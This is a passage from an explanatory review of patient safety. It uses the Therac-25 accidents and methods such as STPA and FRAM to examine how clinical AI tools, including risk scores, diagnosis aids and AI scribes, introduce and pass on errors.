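An AcciMap draws attention to people who were far from the treatment room. In November 1985 the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults shut down the treatment completely, so that an operator could no longer restart it with one key. AECL instead reduced the number of restarts allowed from five to three, and the request was still outstanding when the Tyler accidents happened. If AECL had complied, the first Tyler patient might not have received a second dose.

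Each arrow is the analyst's judgement, however, and some are weaker than they look. One example is an arrow from the lack of a reporting duty to the deaths at Tyler. The hospitals in Ontario and Yakima had reported their suspicions to AECL without being required to, and the FDA knew there had been a problem in Ontario. A legal duty to report might have changed little unless someone also had a duty to investigate.

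### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson, an American engineer and co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, published her own account of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in 2004. She starts from safety constraints, conditions that a system must never violate. For the Therac-25, one constraint was that the strong beam must never reach a patient unless the target and filter were in place. An accident happens when the system's controls do not enforce such a constraint.

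A controller can be a person, a piece of software or an organisation. It acts on a process, receives feedback, and decides what to do next using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, a reasonable decision can be dangerous. The Tyler operator believed her patient had received too little radiation because the screen showed a low dose, so it made sense to continue. AECL believed an overdose was impossible, so it was reasonable to look for an electrical fault in the hospital. Both lacked feedback that could have corrected them.

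This account leads to different repairs than blaming the operator or a faulty line of code would. AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap of the "up" key and tape over its contacts, so that nobody could edit a prescription quickly. After the sixth overdose, it announced a separate sensor to report the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, even if the pulse came from a fault that nobody had yet found.

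*Medical Devices*, Leveson's shorter account of the accidents, also separates safety from reliability. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as evidence that it was safe. Coding errors were behind the Therac-25 accidents, which is unusual. Leveson and Turner note that software more often does what its designers specified, but the specification leaves out a situation that arises in use. STAMP suits such cases well because it can explain accidents in which nothing broke.

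### Ordinary work that combines badly

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from the idea that staff constantly adjust their work to the time, people and equipment available. These adjustments usually succeed, and work would stop without them. Occasionally the normal variations in several tasks coincide and reinforce one another, which Hollnagel compares to resonance in physics.

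A FRAM analyst divides the work into functions, such as "enter the prescription" or "set the magnets", and describes six aspects of each: its input, its output, the preconditions for starting it, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its timing. The analyst then asks how much each output normally varies and which other functions depend on it.

The Tyler accidents fit this account closely. The operator had become fast through practice, which was desirable, and eight seconds was the normal time for setting the magnets, but the combination was dangerous. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the fault reliably. An AECL engineer failed to reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. Testers who typed slowly and carefully could have worked on the machine for years without finding the fault.

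A FRAM analyst who watched the operator might have asked what happened when she typed quickly. But to see the hazard, the analyst would also have needed to know that the software missed late changes. FRAM adds even less to the second Yakima accident, where the counter's return to zero was a plain design error.

### A hazard analysis of computer-aided diagnosis

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies STAMP before an accident happens. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses it to analyse how a clinician works with software that suggests a diagnosis from medical data such as an image.

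The analysis begins by identifying losses, which are the outcomes to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. The losses here were harm to the patient, delayed or wrong treatment, unreliable diagnoses, and loss of the clinician's trust in the system. One hazard was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Another was algorithm aversion, in which a clinician rejects good advice because it comes from a machine. The other three hazards were unclear or inconsistent explanations, a breakdown in communication, and a mismatch between what the system reported and what the clinician understood.

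Hagiwara and colleagues then turned each hazard into a constraint. Two of the constraints only instruct the clinician, who "must not rely too heavily" on the system and must avoid algorithm aversion. Such a constraint protects nobody until a designer turns it into something the system does. AECL made a similar demand of operators when it let them copy treatment values with the return key and assumed they would check each one.

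In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get. In Hagiwara and colleagues' analysis, the clinician runs the diagnostic system, asks it for clarification, verifies its output and makes the final decision. The system supplies a diagnosis, and a separate module generates an explanation. They left out data quality, algorithm faults and imaging equipment, so they could not trace a hazard from a bad scan to a wrong decision.

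The third step is to search for unsafe control actions. The analyst checks every action in the control structure against the four ways an action can be unsafe. The diagnostic examples in the table reflect problems that Hagiwara and colleagues identified, except the last, which is an illustration.

| Kind of unsafe action | Therac-25 | Computer-aided diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something fails to act when action is needed | The machine pauses after an overdose when it should shut down | The clinician does not verify the diagnosis |
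| The action itself creates a hazard | The beam comes on with the turntable in the wrong position | The system gives a misleading diagnosis |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software moves on before it has registered the operator's correction | The system's output arrives late |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The beam continues until the detectors give three high readings in a row, which takes 0.3 seconds | The clinician stops reviewing the case after one reassuring explanation |

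Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions. In the last step, they asked what could cause each one and arrived at 22 loss scenarios. In one, the system gives a technically correct explanation that does not match how the clinician thinks about the disease, and the clinician misreads it. They state that the scenarios cover the full space of relevant interaction failures, but it is safer to assume, as they also accept, that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness.

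From these results they derived six guidelines for designers:

- Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
- Show the system's status and how confident it is in the diagnosis.
- Let clinicians ask for further explanation when they need it.
- Encourage calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the tool is in the case at hand.
- Keep different explanations consistent, and point out where they conflict.
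- Limit mental effort and fit the tool into the clinical workflow.

They also built a prototype screen that displays the system's confidence, a score for how well different explanations agree, prompts to review the case, and a summary written by a language model. They acknowledge that two scores might add to clinicians' mental load, and that clinicians might rely on the summary without reading the explanations beneath it. The remedies therefore introduce new hazards, which would justify another round of STPA.

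In the validation, Hagiwara and colleagues tested only one idea behind the guidelines, that disagreement between explanations can warn a clinician to look more closely. They used 40 images of moles and melanomas and AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Two methods marked the parts of each image that had most influenced the classifier. Their agreement, measured as the area both marked divided by the area either marked, averaged 0.13, where 1 would mean identical regions. Two other methods, which scored the importance of visual concepts, agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70 on a different scale.

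Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or below as low agreement, which could trigger a warning. On the first measure, the average score is 0.13 and the reported variance is 0.01, so at least four in five images must score below 0.4. Clinicians would see the warning on most images and could easily learn to ignore it, as the Therac-25's operators learned to ignore fault messages. In the paper's own example, the system confidently labels a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and the clinician looks again because of a "low" score of 0.363, which is nearly three times the average.

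The test did not examine whether low agreement was associated with wrong diagnoses, and no clinician used the screen. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations can agree yet all reflect the same error, and they plan studies with clinicians. The guidelines are reasonable, clearly argued design advice, but nobody has yet shown that they make diagnosis safer.

### An insulin pump in intensive care

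A University of York project looked at a tool with more freedom to act, an AI-based pump that would give insulin to intensive care patients. In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people about the pump: four patients, 13 staff from one English hospital, five technology developers and four people who worked on regulation or standards. The subject was assurance, which means justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

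The interviewers used a scenario in which three versions of the pump treat a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis. With the manual pump, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, programs the pump, and adjusts the dose as blood sugar results come in. The automated pump checks barcodes, programs itself, and calls the nurse only when the standard protocol seems unlikely to work. The autonomous pump chooses the protocol, measures blood sugar continuously, and adjusts the dose by itself within set limits.

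Some people in every group interviewed thought that AI could reduce errors, since a machine does not get tired or distracted. One patient said that people tend to accept whatever technology the NHS approves. Sujan and colleagues are more cautious, and think it overly simplistic to believe that automation improves safety by removing human error. They conclude that assurance has to cover the whole system of care as well as the technology, and that developers need to know more about existing safety standards. The interviews took place in 2019 and were about an imagined pump, so they record expectations about safety and cannot show how often such a pump would cause harm.

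The team also used FRAM to study how intensive care staff manage infusions. It published the analysis as *Muddling through in the intensive care unit*, which the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* lists among the project's papers. The pump is a good case for comparing methods because each method leads an analyst to ask a different question about it. The table gives an illustrative question for each method. It also adds fault trees, an older method in which an analyst works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, often assigning a probability to each.

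| Method | A question about the pump | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Could the blood sugar sensor and the dose limit fail together? | Gives a probability when failure rates are known | Tends to leave out what nobody can quantify |
| STPA | What if a nurse stops the patient's feed and the pump has no record of it? | Finds unsafe actions even when every part works | Does not estimate how often they will happen |
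| FRAM | How do nurses complete their checks for a patient with twelve infusions? | Describes the work as staff really do it | Has little to observe before the pump is in use |
| Interviews | Who would question a dose that the pump had chosen? | Reveal misplaced trust and practical worries | Record opinions, which may be wrong |

FRAM would suit the manual version of the pump, and STPA the autonomous one. Patients in the unit can receive 6 to 12 infusions at once. If each infusion needed 70 manual checks, a nurse setting up twelve would have to do 840, and she has probably found ways to get through them that no protocol describes. Some of her habits may protect the patient, such as looking at the drip site while she reads the label. Designers who replaced the label check with a barcode scan could unknowingly remove that protection.

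### Time, judgement and numbers

STPA and FRAM take time and expertise. Hagiwara and colleagues note that STPA requires detailed knowledge of both the system and the clinical workflow, which varies between hospitals. Analysts can save effort by drawing a narrower boundary around the system, but they then ignore whatever lies outside it. Supporters can reply that repairs after an accident take longer. AECL took more than two years after the Tyler accidents to correct the Therac-25, and for about six months of that period regulators advised against routine use of the machine. This is a good argument for analysing a device that can kill quickly, but a weaker one for analysing a tool that drafts appointment letters.

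The results also depend on the analyst, as they do with the health informatics models. Hagiwara and colleagues respond that readers can trace each of their guidelines to particular unsafe actions. That makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but another team might still draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

Neither method produces probabilities, but Leveson replies that bad probabilities can be worse than none. AECL's 1983 fault tree left out programming errors. It gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 in a billion that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either figure. The claim that the machine had become 100,000 times safer probably did direct harm. Yakima's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, the staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction"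 when their first patient was burned.

This reply is a valid objection to invented numbers, but hospitals can measure some things, such as how often clinicians accept a wrong diagnosis from a particular tool. They need such figures to decide which of twenty possible hazards to spend money on. Hospitals can use STPA to list the hazards and local data to estimate how often they occur, then include both in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its setting.

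All four accounts explain the Therac-25 accidents well, but analysts apply them with hindsight. Some of the most useful advice at the time did not depend on any of them. In September 1985, after the Ontario overdose, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a device, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator and the clinic's lawyer then asked AECL for one. AECL announced it in February 1987, less than three weeks after the sixth patient received an overdose with the turntable in the wrong position.

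## How bad data and AI-written records pass errors on

An error can enter a clinical AI tool from outside, through the data it learned from or the records it reads, whereas the Therac-25 overdoses began with faults inside the machine. The AI tool then passes the error on even though it is working as its developers intended. Researchers have studied four ways this can happen: a badly chosen target, a change in the patients, a forecast that alters treatment, and a false statement in an AI-written note. They have observed the early steps of most of these cascades in real care, but their evidence about the eventual effect on patients comes mostly from calculation, experiment or inference.

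### Predicting cost instead of illness

Hospitals do not record how much help a patient needs, so a developer who wants to predict it has to use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. One widely used algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and its users took a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness.

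In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they used data on 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black. They also cited industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

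The error began with unequal access to care, because health services had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two people have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists easily and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $7,500 will turn the second patient away, even if the model predicts both costs perfectly, because the programme uses cost to decide who is ill.

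Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap between score and illness in the records of real patients. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate does not show how many people became more ill because they went without help.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, argues that cost would have counted as a reliable, well-measured quantity under a conventional check, and the model would have passed. Testers who only compare predictions with the recorded target cannot tell whether it is the right target to predict.

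The 2019 figures describe one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a much fairer and more accurate version, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Researchers also have better ways to look for the fault, such as AEquity, a 2025 method that compares how well a model can learn each possible target for different groups of patients. Its developers tested it on a similar problem, using 1,024 patients (3% of their data) with equal numbers of Black and White people. They compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets, and report that this small sample was enough to detect the biased target and help choose a fairer one.

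Such a method can only choose among the targets it is given, and the alternatives have weaknesses too. A count of chronic conditions measures illness more directly than a bill does, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor will also have fewer diagnoses on record. Changing the target can therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

### When the patients change and the model does not

A model with a sensible target can still become less useful over time because of drift, a change in its performance caused by changes in patients, practice or data. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to veterans, uses a model called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each primary care patient's chance of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. Its developers trained version 2.5 on records from 2016, and the VHA began using it in January 2019. Several VHA programmes treat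 veterans in the top tenth of scores as high risk.

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, reviewed the records of 7.2 million veterans. They used the original formula to recalculate the algorithm's risk scores for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked who had been admitted to hospital or died by the following March.

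| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who entered hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Veterans in the high-risk group | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy (all correct classifications) | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The small rise in the false positive rate meant 18,288 more false positives among more than five million veterans, and the positive predictive value fell by more than a fifth. The model's accuracy and AUC remained stable, so anyone monitoring only those two metrics would have missed the change.

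Most of the fall in positive predictive value occurred because fewer veterans were admitted to hospital or died. The high-risk group always contains a tenth of the veterans, however many are actually at risk, so when these outcomes become rarer, more of the group must be false positives. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level, the rarer outcome alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to 14.4%, almost the figure that Kolla and colleagues found. The model still ranked veterans about as well as before, but the fixed size of the group no longer matched the number at risk.

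Kolla and colleagues also attribute some of the drift to changes in the model's inputs, such as clinic visits, telehealth and laboratory results. The evidence for this is weaker, because retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift. The timing points to the COVID-19 pandemic, since they found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and most of the inputs that shifted did so between 2019 and 2020. People also avoided hospitals during the pandemic, so fewer admissions may not mean that veterans were healthier, and the model's target may have become a poorer sign of illness.

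The drift also affected a measure that managers use to judge care. Several VHA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a visit for palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false positives among those who received a visit rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. A manager could easily have taken the stable share to mean that the same kind of patient was still getting help.

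Kolla and colleagues observed all of this in the records of a working health service, but they did not measure harm to patients. A visit prompted by a false positive is not necessarily wasted, because a veteran who stays out of hospital for 90 days may still benefit from palliative care.

Recalibration, the usual remedy, adjusts the predicted probabilities to match current outcomes. It would do little here because common methods keep patients in the same order, so the same people would remain in the top tenth. Kolla and colleagues suggest retraining the model after a large, lasting change, or using a flexible threshold. For example, the VHA could flag everyone above a chosen level of risk. Fewer patients would then be flagged when risk fell, provided the probabilities were well calibrated.

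They did the analysis between January 2023 and December 2024, years after the pandemic began. It is hard to tell how often drift goes unnoticed elsewhere. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring tools after they launch but contained little mature evidence from tools in routine care.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

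A medical prediction can change treatment and so change what happens to the patient. If a high risk score prompts a nurse to visit a veteran and her visit keeps him out of hospital, the prediction will look like a false positive in the records even though it helped him. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the established term "performative predictions" for predictions of this kind. In one of its examples, a high predicted chance of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies as a result.

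*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a prediction model can seem accurate while it harms people. In its hypothetical case, a hospital gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it are the ones it was helping.

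Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. In this invented example, radiotherapy raises the number who survive for six months from 20 to 40 in the fast-growing group and does nothing for the slow-growing group.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: the hospital treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
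| After: it treats only patients with a good forecast | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. Before the change there were 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which makes 10,000 pairs. The model ranked 3,600 of them correctly and tied on 4,800, so the AUC was (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000, or 0.60. Afterwards there were 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranked 4,800 correctly and tied on 4,000, so the AUC was (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71. The model appeared to improve because the 20 additional deaths were among patients for whom it had predicted a poor outcome.

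A calibration check would reveal a problem at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But an analyst who did not know why survival was lower might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it on the new data. It would then predict 20%, the hospital would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and the forecast would come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes. Even perfect calibration after launch therefore does not show that a model is helping.

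*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical case, a hospital offers the machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them receive it. They die, and after retraining the model predicts 0%. Even if the machine has improved since the older records were made, the hospital can't learn this from its recent records, because none of these patients were treated with it.

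A good model can look inaccurate when doctors act on its warnings. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the low blood pressure never develops, and the warnings look like false alarms. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off, even though its warnings had helped prevent the low blood pressure.

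A change in AUC can thus be good or bad news, depending on what the hospital did before and whom it now treats. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a simple setting:

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
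| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row, and the sepsis model resembles the last. The table applies only when there are two groups of patients, the mix of patients stays the same, and staff always follow the model's threshold. Real wards are more complicated, and the AUC could also fall because a model performs worse at a new hospital. The table is best used as a reason to distrust the AUC after launch, since a hospital that judged a model by its AUC could easily be wrong.

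This is the least observed of the four errors. The radiotherapy and intensive care cases are hypothetical, and the rest of the argument is mathematics and simulation. But the conditions for it do exist in practice. In small cell lung cancer, for instance, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Whether that harms patients depends on how much the treatment would have helped them, which the scores do not measure.

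Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. In such a trial, only some clinicians, chosen at random, have access to the model. Comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients shows whether the model helps, however accurate it looks. Balcarcel and colleagues agree, but warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also discuss models that predict each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without it, and the hospital would know whom to treat. Building one requires data from trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

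*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced when retraining a model, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Both methods depend on some doctors having ignored the model, because no such patients exist if every doctor follows it. A hospital would also need to know whether its predictions are affecting outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a statistical test to detect this.

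### Errors in AI-written notes

An AI scribe can introduce an error in a single consultation, and everyone who later relies on the note may inherit it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes in August 2026 using 142 consultations: 57 recorded British ones between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American ones, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes in total, with one scribe writing two versions of each note.

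To find errors, an AI model first read each note 12 times, looking for a different kind of problem on each of the first 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of those 5,898 with the transcript, with instructions to reject any they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements.

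The panel confirmed 618 findings. Several passes sometimes found the same mistake, so these represent roughly 265 distinct errors. At least one appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The six largest groups were:

| Error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | A note gave half the paracetamol dose that the clinician had stated |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
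| Missing diagnosis | 53 | A note included advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | A note of a telephone call described a rash as if the clinician had examined it |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that nobody had yet booked appeared as complete |

Some of these errors could change treatment. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not capture the patient's answer to a question about allergies, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the notes recorded the splint as fitted. Published lists of scribe errors had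 no category for this kind of error.

The audit probably overstates some problems. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would have supplied the patient's name and sex. If the invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The rate also ranged from 13.5% in one set of written scenarios to 43.4% in the British recordings, so the overall figure depends on the mix of material that Fox and colleagues chose.

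The researchers carried out the study at Composo and build commercial tools for evaluating AI, which gives them an interest in showing that AI scribes need checking. They did not use their own products to measure the errors, and they published their prompts, model versions and confirmed findings. They withheld the scribes' names and the notes, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot check the figures for each product.

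Two clinicians checked samples without knowing what the panel had decided. One, a physician and co-author, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and the other, an independent clinician, upheld all 12 of hers. Both also upheld all 13 findings the panel had rejected, which were mixed in with the confirmed ones. The samples can't show whether the panel was too strict or the clinicians tended to accept whatever someone had flagged.

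### Why audits of scribes disagree

The most useful part of the audit may be Fox and colleagues' test of their own method. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and varied the reviewers' instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was a reasonable case for doing so. The lenient one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor.

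| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

About a quarter or nearly all of the same notes could therefore be reported as containing an error, depending on how errors were counted. Changing only the instruction made Claude Opus 5 uphold more than eight times as many errors. Under the strict instruction, replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 roughly doubled the share of notes judged to contain an error. A hospital can learn little from a supplier's error rate without knowing how the supplier counted errors.

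The standard of review also affects which errors appear most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers, but 23.1% in this one. The panel confirmed 6.1% of possible omissions, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. A reviewer can check whether a statement appears in a transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a busy reader might not look. The scribes and consultations also differed between the audits, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

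Studies that count errors in the same way can get similar results. In one study, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and 18% had accidental omissions. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the notes they studied.

The audit did not compare AI notes with notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so it cannot show whether AI scribes make records worse. One supplier's study found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same consultations. This suggests AI scribes are worse on this measure, but the supplier had an interest in the result and relied on a single yes-or-no rating.

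### Errors that clinicians report

Evidence from real consultations confirms that such errors occur, but does not show how often. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians in a large American hospital system submitted through a scribe's app. The data covered 50,123 consultations by 470 physicians between June 2024 and October 2025. Only 55 of the physicians wrote comments, 467 in all.

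Dai and colleagues set aside 77 comments that did not concern safety and used software to group the rest by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medicines, including misspelled names, wrong doses and incomplete instructions for changing a dose gradually. Other comments described discussions of surgery that the scribe had left out, conditions it had invented, and statements it had attributed to the wrong person.

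Dividing 72 by 50,123, which gives 0.14%, does not show how often scribes get medicines wrong in consultations, because physicians can correct an error without reporting it and cannot report one they have missed. Missed errors are also the most likely to reach the next reader. The reports depend heavily on who writes them. One physician submitted 151 comments, and a group of comments about sleep medicine, 17.2% of the total, seems to come mainly from a single specialist. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signals that problems exist. In a separate survey, some physicians praised the scribes' accuracy and said that their notes needed little editing.

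Harmful AI advice can get past a clinician and into the patient record. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that in a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The tool gave advice rather than acting as a scribe, but the resulting records could mislead later readers just as a scribe's errors could.

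### When one AI reads what another wrote

The next reader of a record may be another AI model. Hospitals already use language models to summarise records, which increasingly contain AI-written text. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested whether an unsupported diagnosis would pass from one model to the next. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an American database that predates AI-written notes.

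For each admission, the researchers chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the record. To make the control version, the model Qwen3.8-27B reworded a passage from a clinician's note without changing its meaning. It then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as a possibility, for example as something doctors suspected or had not ruled out. A second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, read each version of the full record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay.

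Liu and colleagues counted the diagnosis as passed on only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control. AI had rewritten the passage in both versions, so AI wording alone could not explain the difference.

| Condition | Diagnosis often seen with the patient's illness | Diagnosis rarely seen with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Same summaries, judged by a different model | 23.8% | 15.6% |
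| A different model added the diagnosis | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Five other models wrote the summary | 5.8% to 31.2% | 2.5% to 23.9% |

In the main experiment, the second model repeated the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases when the diagnosis fitted the patient's illness and a sixth when it did not, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rates in the third row may be lower because the added text was shorter. The other model typically added five or six words, compared with 16 in the main experiment, and additions of similar length spread at similar rates.

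The summary stated the suspected diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This is reassuring, but the second model was instructed to keep any uncertainty exactly as the notes expressed it. Results might differ in a hospital whose software lacks that instruction.

The two models whose summaries scored highest for accuracy also repeated the added suspected diagnosis most often. This makes sense because a faithful summary includes what the record contains, and the summarizing models had no simple way to detect that the suspicion was baseless. Choosing a better model to write summaries may therefore do little to stop this kind of error. Ordinary quality scores barely changed when the false suspicion was present, so they did not reveal the error either.

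A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated judgement on 22. He judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses unsupported, because others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 had passed into the summary, and he thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The team had chosen half the pairs because the added diagnosis had spread, so seven in 14 does not estimate how often this happens.

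Accurate AI text can also make later summaries less accurate. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records. When these made up half of the record, the final summary's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when copied extracts of human notes took up the same space. The effect was consistent but modest, about half the normal variation between two attempts at the same summary. Having AI reword human notes made almost no difference, so the effect came from the AI summaries' content, not their style.

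The study involved no patients or working hospitals, and its models were fairly small so that the team could run them on its own computers. Liu and colleagues tested only suspected diagnoses, so their rates cannot be applied to a confident false statement such as the invented aspirin allergy. They also did not follow an error through several rounds of writing. In a real hospital, the original note would stay in the record beside the summary that repeated it, and a doctor who found the same suspected diagnosis in both could easily mistake the copy for a second opinion.

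## How clinicians catch or pass on a wrong output

A clinician who receives a wrong AI output can stop the error or pass it on to the patient. To stop it, she has to notice the output, understand it, check it against other evidence and override it.

Some software marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. A radiologist who has already dismissed many false marks that day may barely look at the next one. If she does look, she may not know whether the mark indicates a high or low likelihood of an aneurysm. Checking it takes time and skill, because the software can mark a normal loop in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Even a radiologist who is almost sure that the mark is false may order another scan. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), two of the nine radiologists tested said they would feel compelled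 to follow up a positive AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

Software can also mislead a clinician by marking nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. Many radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study trusted that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

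### Following wrong advice

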